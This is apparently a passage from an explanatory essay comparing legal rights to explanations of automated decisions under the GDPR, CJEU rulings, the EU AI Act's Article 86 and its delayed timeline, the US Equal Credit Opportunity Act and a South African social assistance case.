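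Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when an automated decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then still demand that a human step in, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved under Article 15.

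An organisation might try to avoid these duties by arguing that software didn't make the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders decided. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 when an official reviews it but nearly always follows the computer's output.

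The same court ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

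Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. A person affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that made it what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include many of those used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Most of the Act still applies from 2 August 2026, but the requirements for these high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). In Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is not in that chapter, so the right to an explanation appears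 to have existed since August. But the delayed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk for this purpose until December 2027. A court may have to settle the point.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they turn down an application. Congress passed it to prevent discrimination, but every refused applicant is entitled to the reasons, whatever her sex or race. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just reply that she failed to reach the required score. The duty doesn't require the lender to reconsider, and, as the Apple Card customers found, it doesn't cover someone who gets a card with a low limit.

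| Law | What a refused person can get | Does she need to show a group disparity? | Can it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation | an explanation, and often human review and a way to contest the decision | No | Yes, if the reviewer is persuaded |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Not by itself |
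| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, duty to give reasons | specific reasons for a refusal of credit | No | Not by itself |
| South African constitution, as the High Court applied it | social assistance, if she can't support herself | No | Yes, unless the appeal court disagrees |

Only the South African case concerns a right to what the person applied for. The constitution gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, so a system that turns them away fails them, even if it treats applicants evenly. The European and American rules concern how an organisation decides and what it has to tell people afterwards.

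In the US, the applicant who scored 85% at a bank that requires 90% might learn that her credit history is short and that she has too many recent loans. Both reasons could be true, and both explain why her score is not higher, but she would not learn from them that the bank expected her to repay. In the EU, where a bank has to explain the principles it actually applied, she has a better argument for being told about the threshold. She could also give her side and ask for a human to review her case. If the reviewer checked everything, found no errors and applied the same threshold, the bank could refuse her again and would probably have met its obligations.
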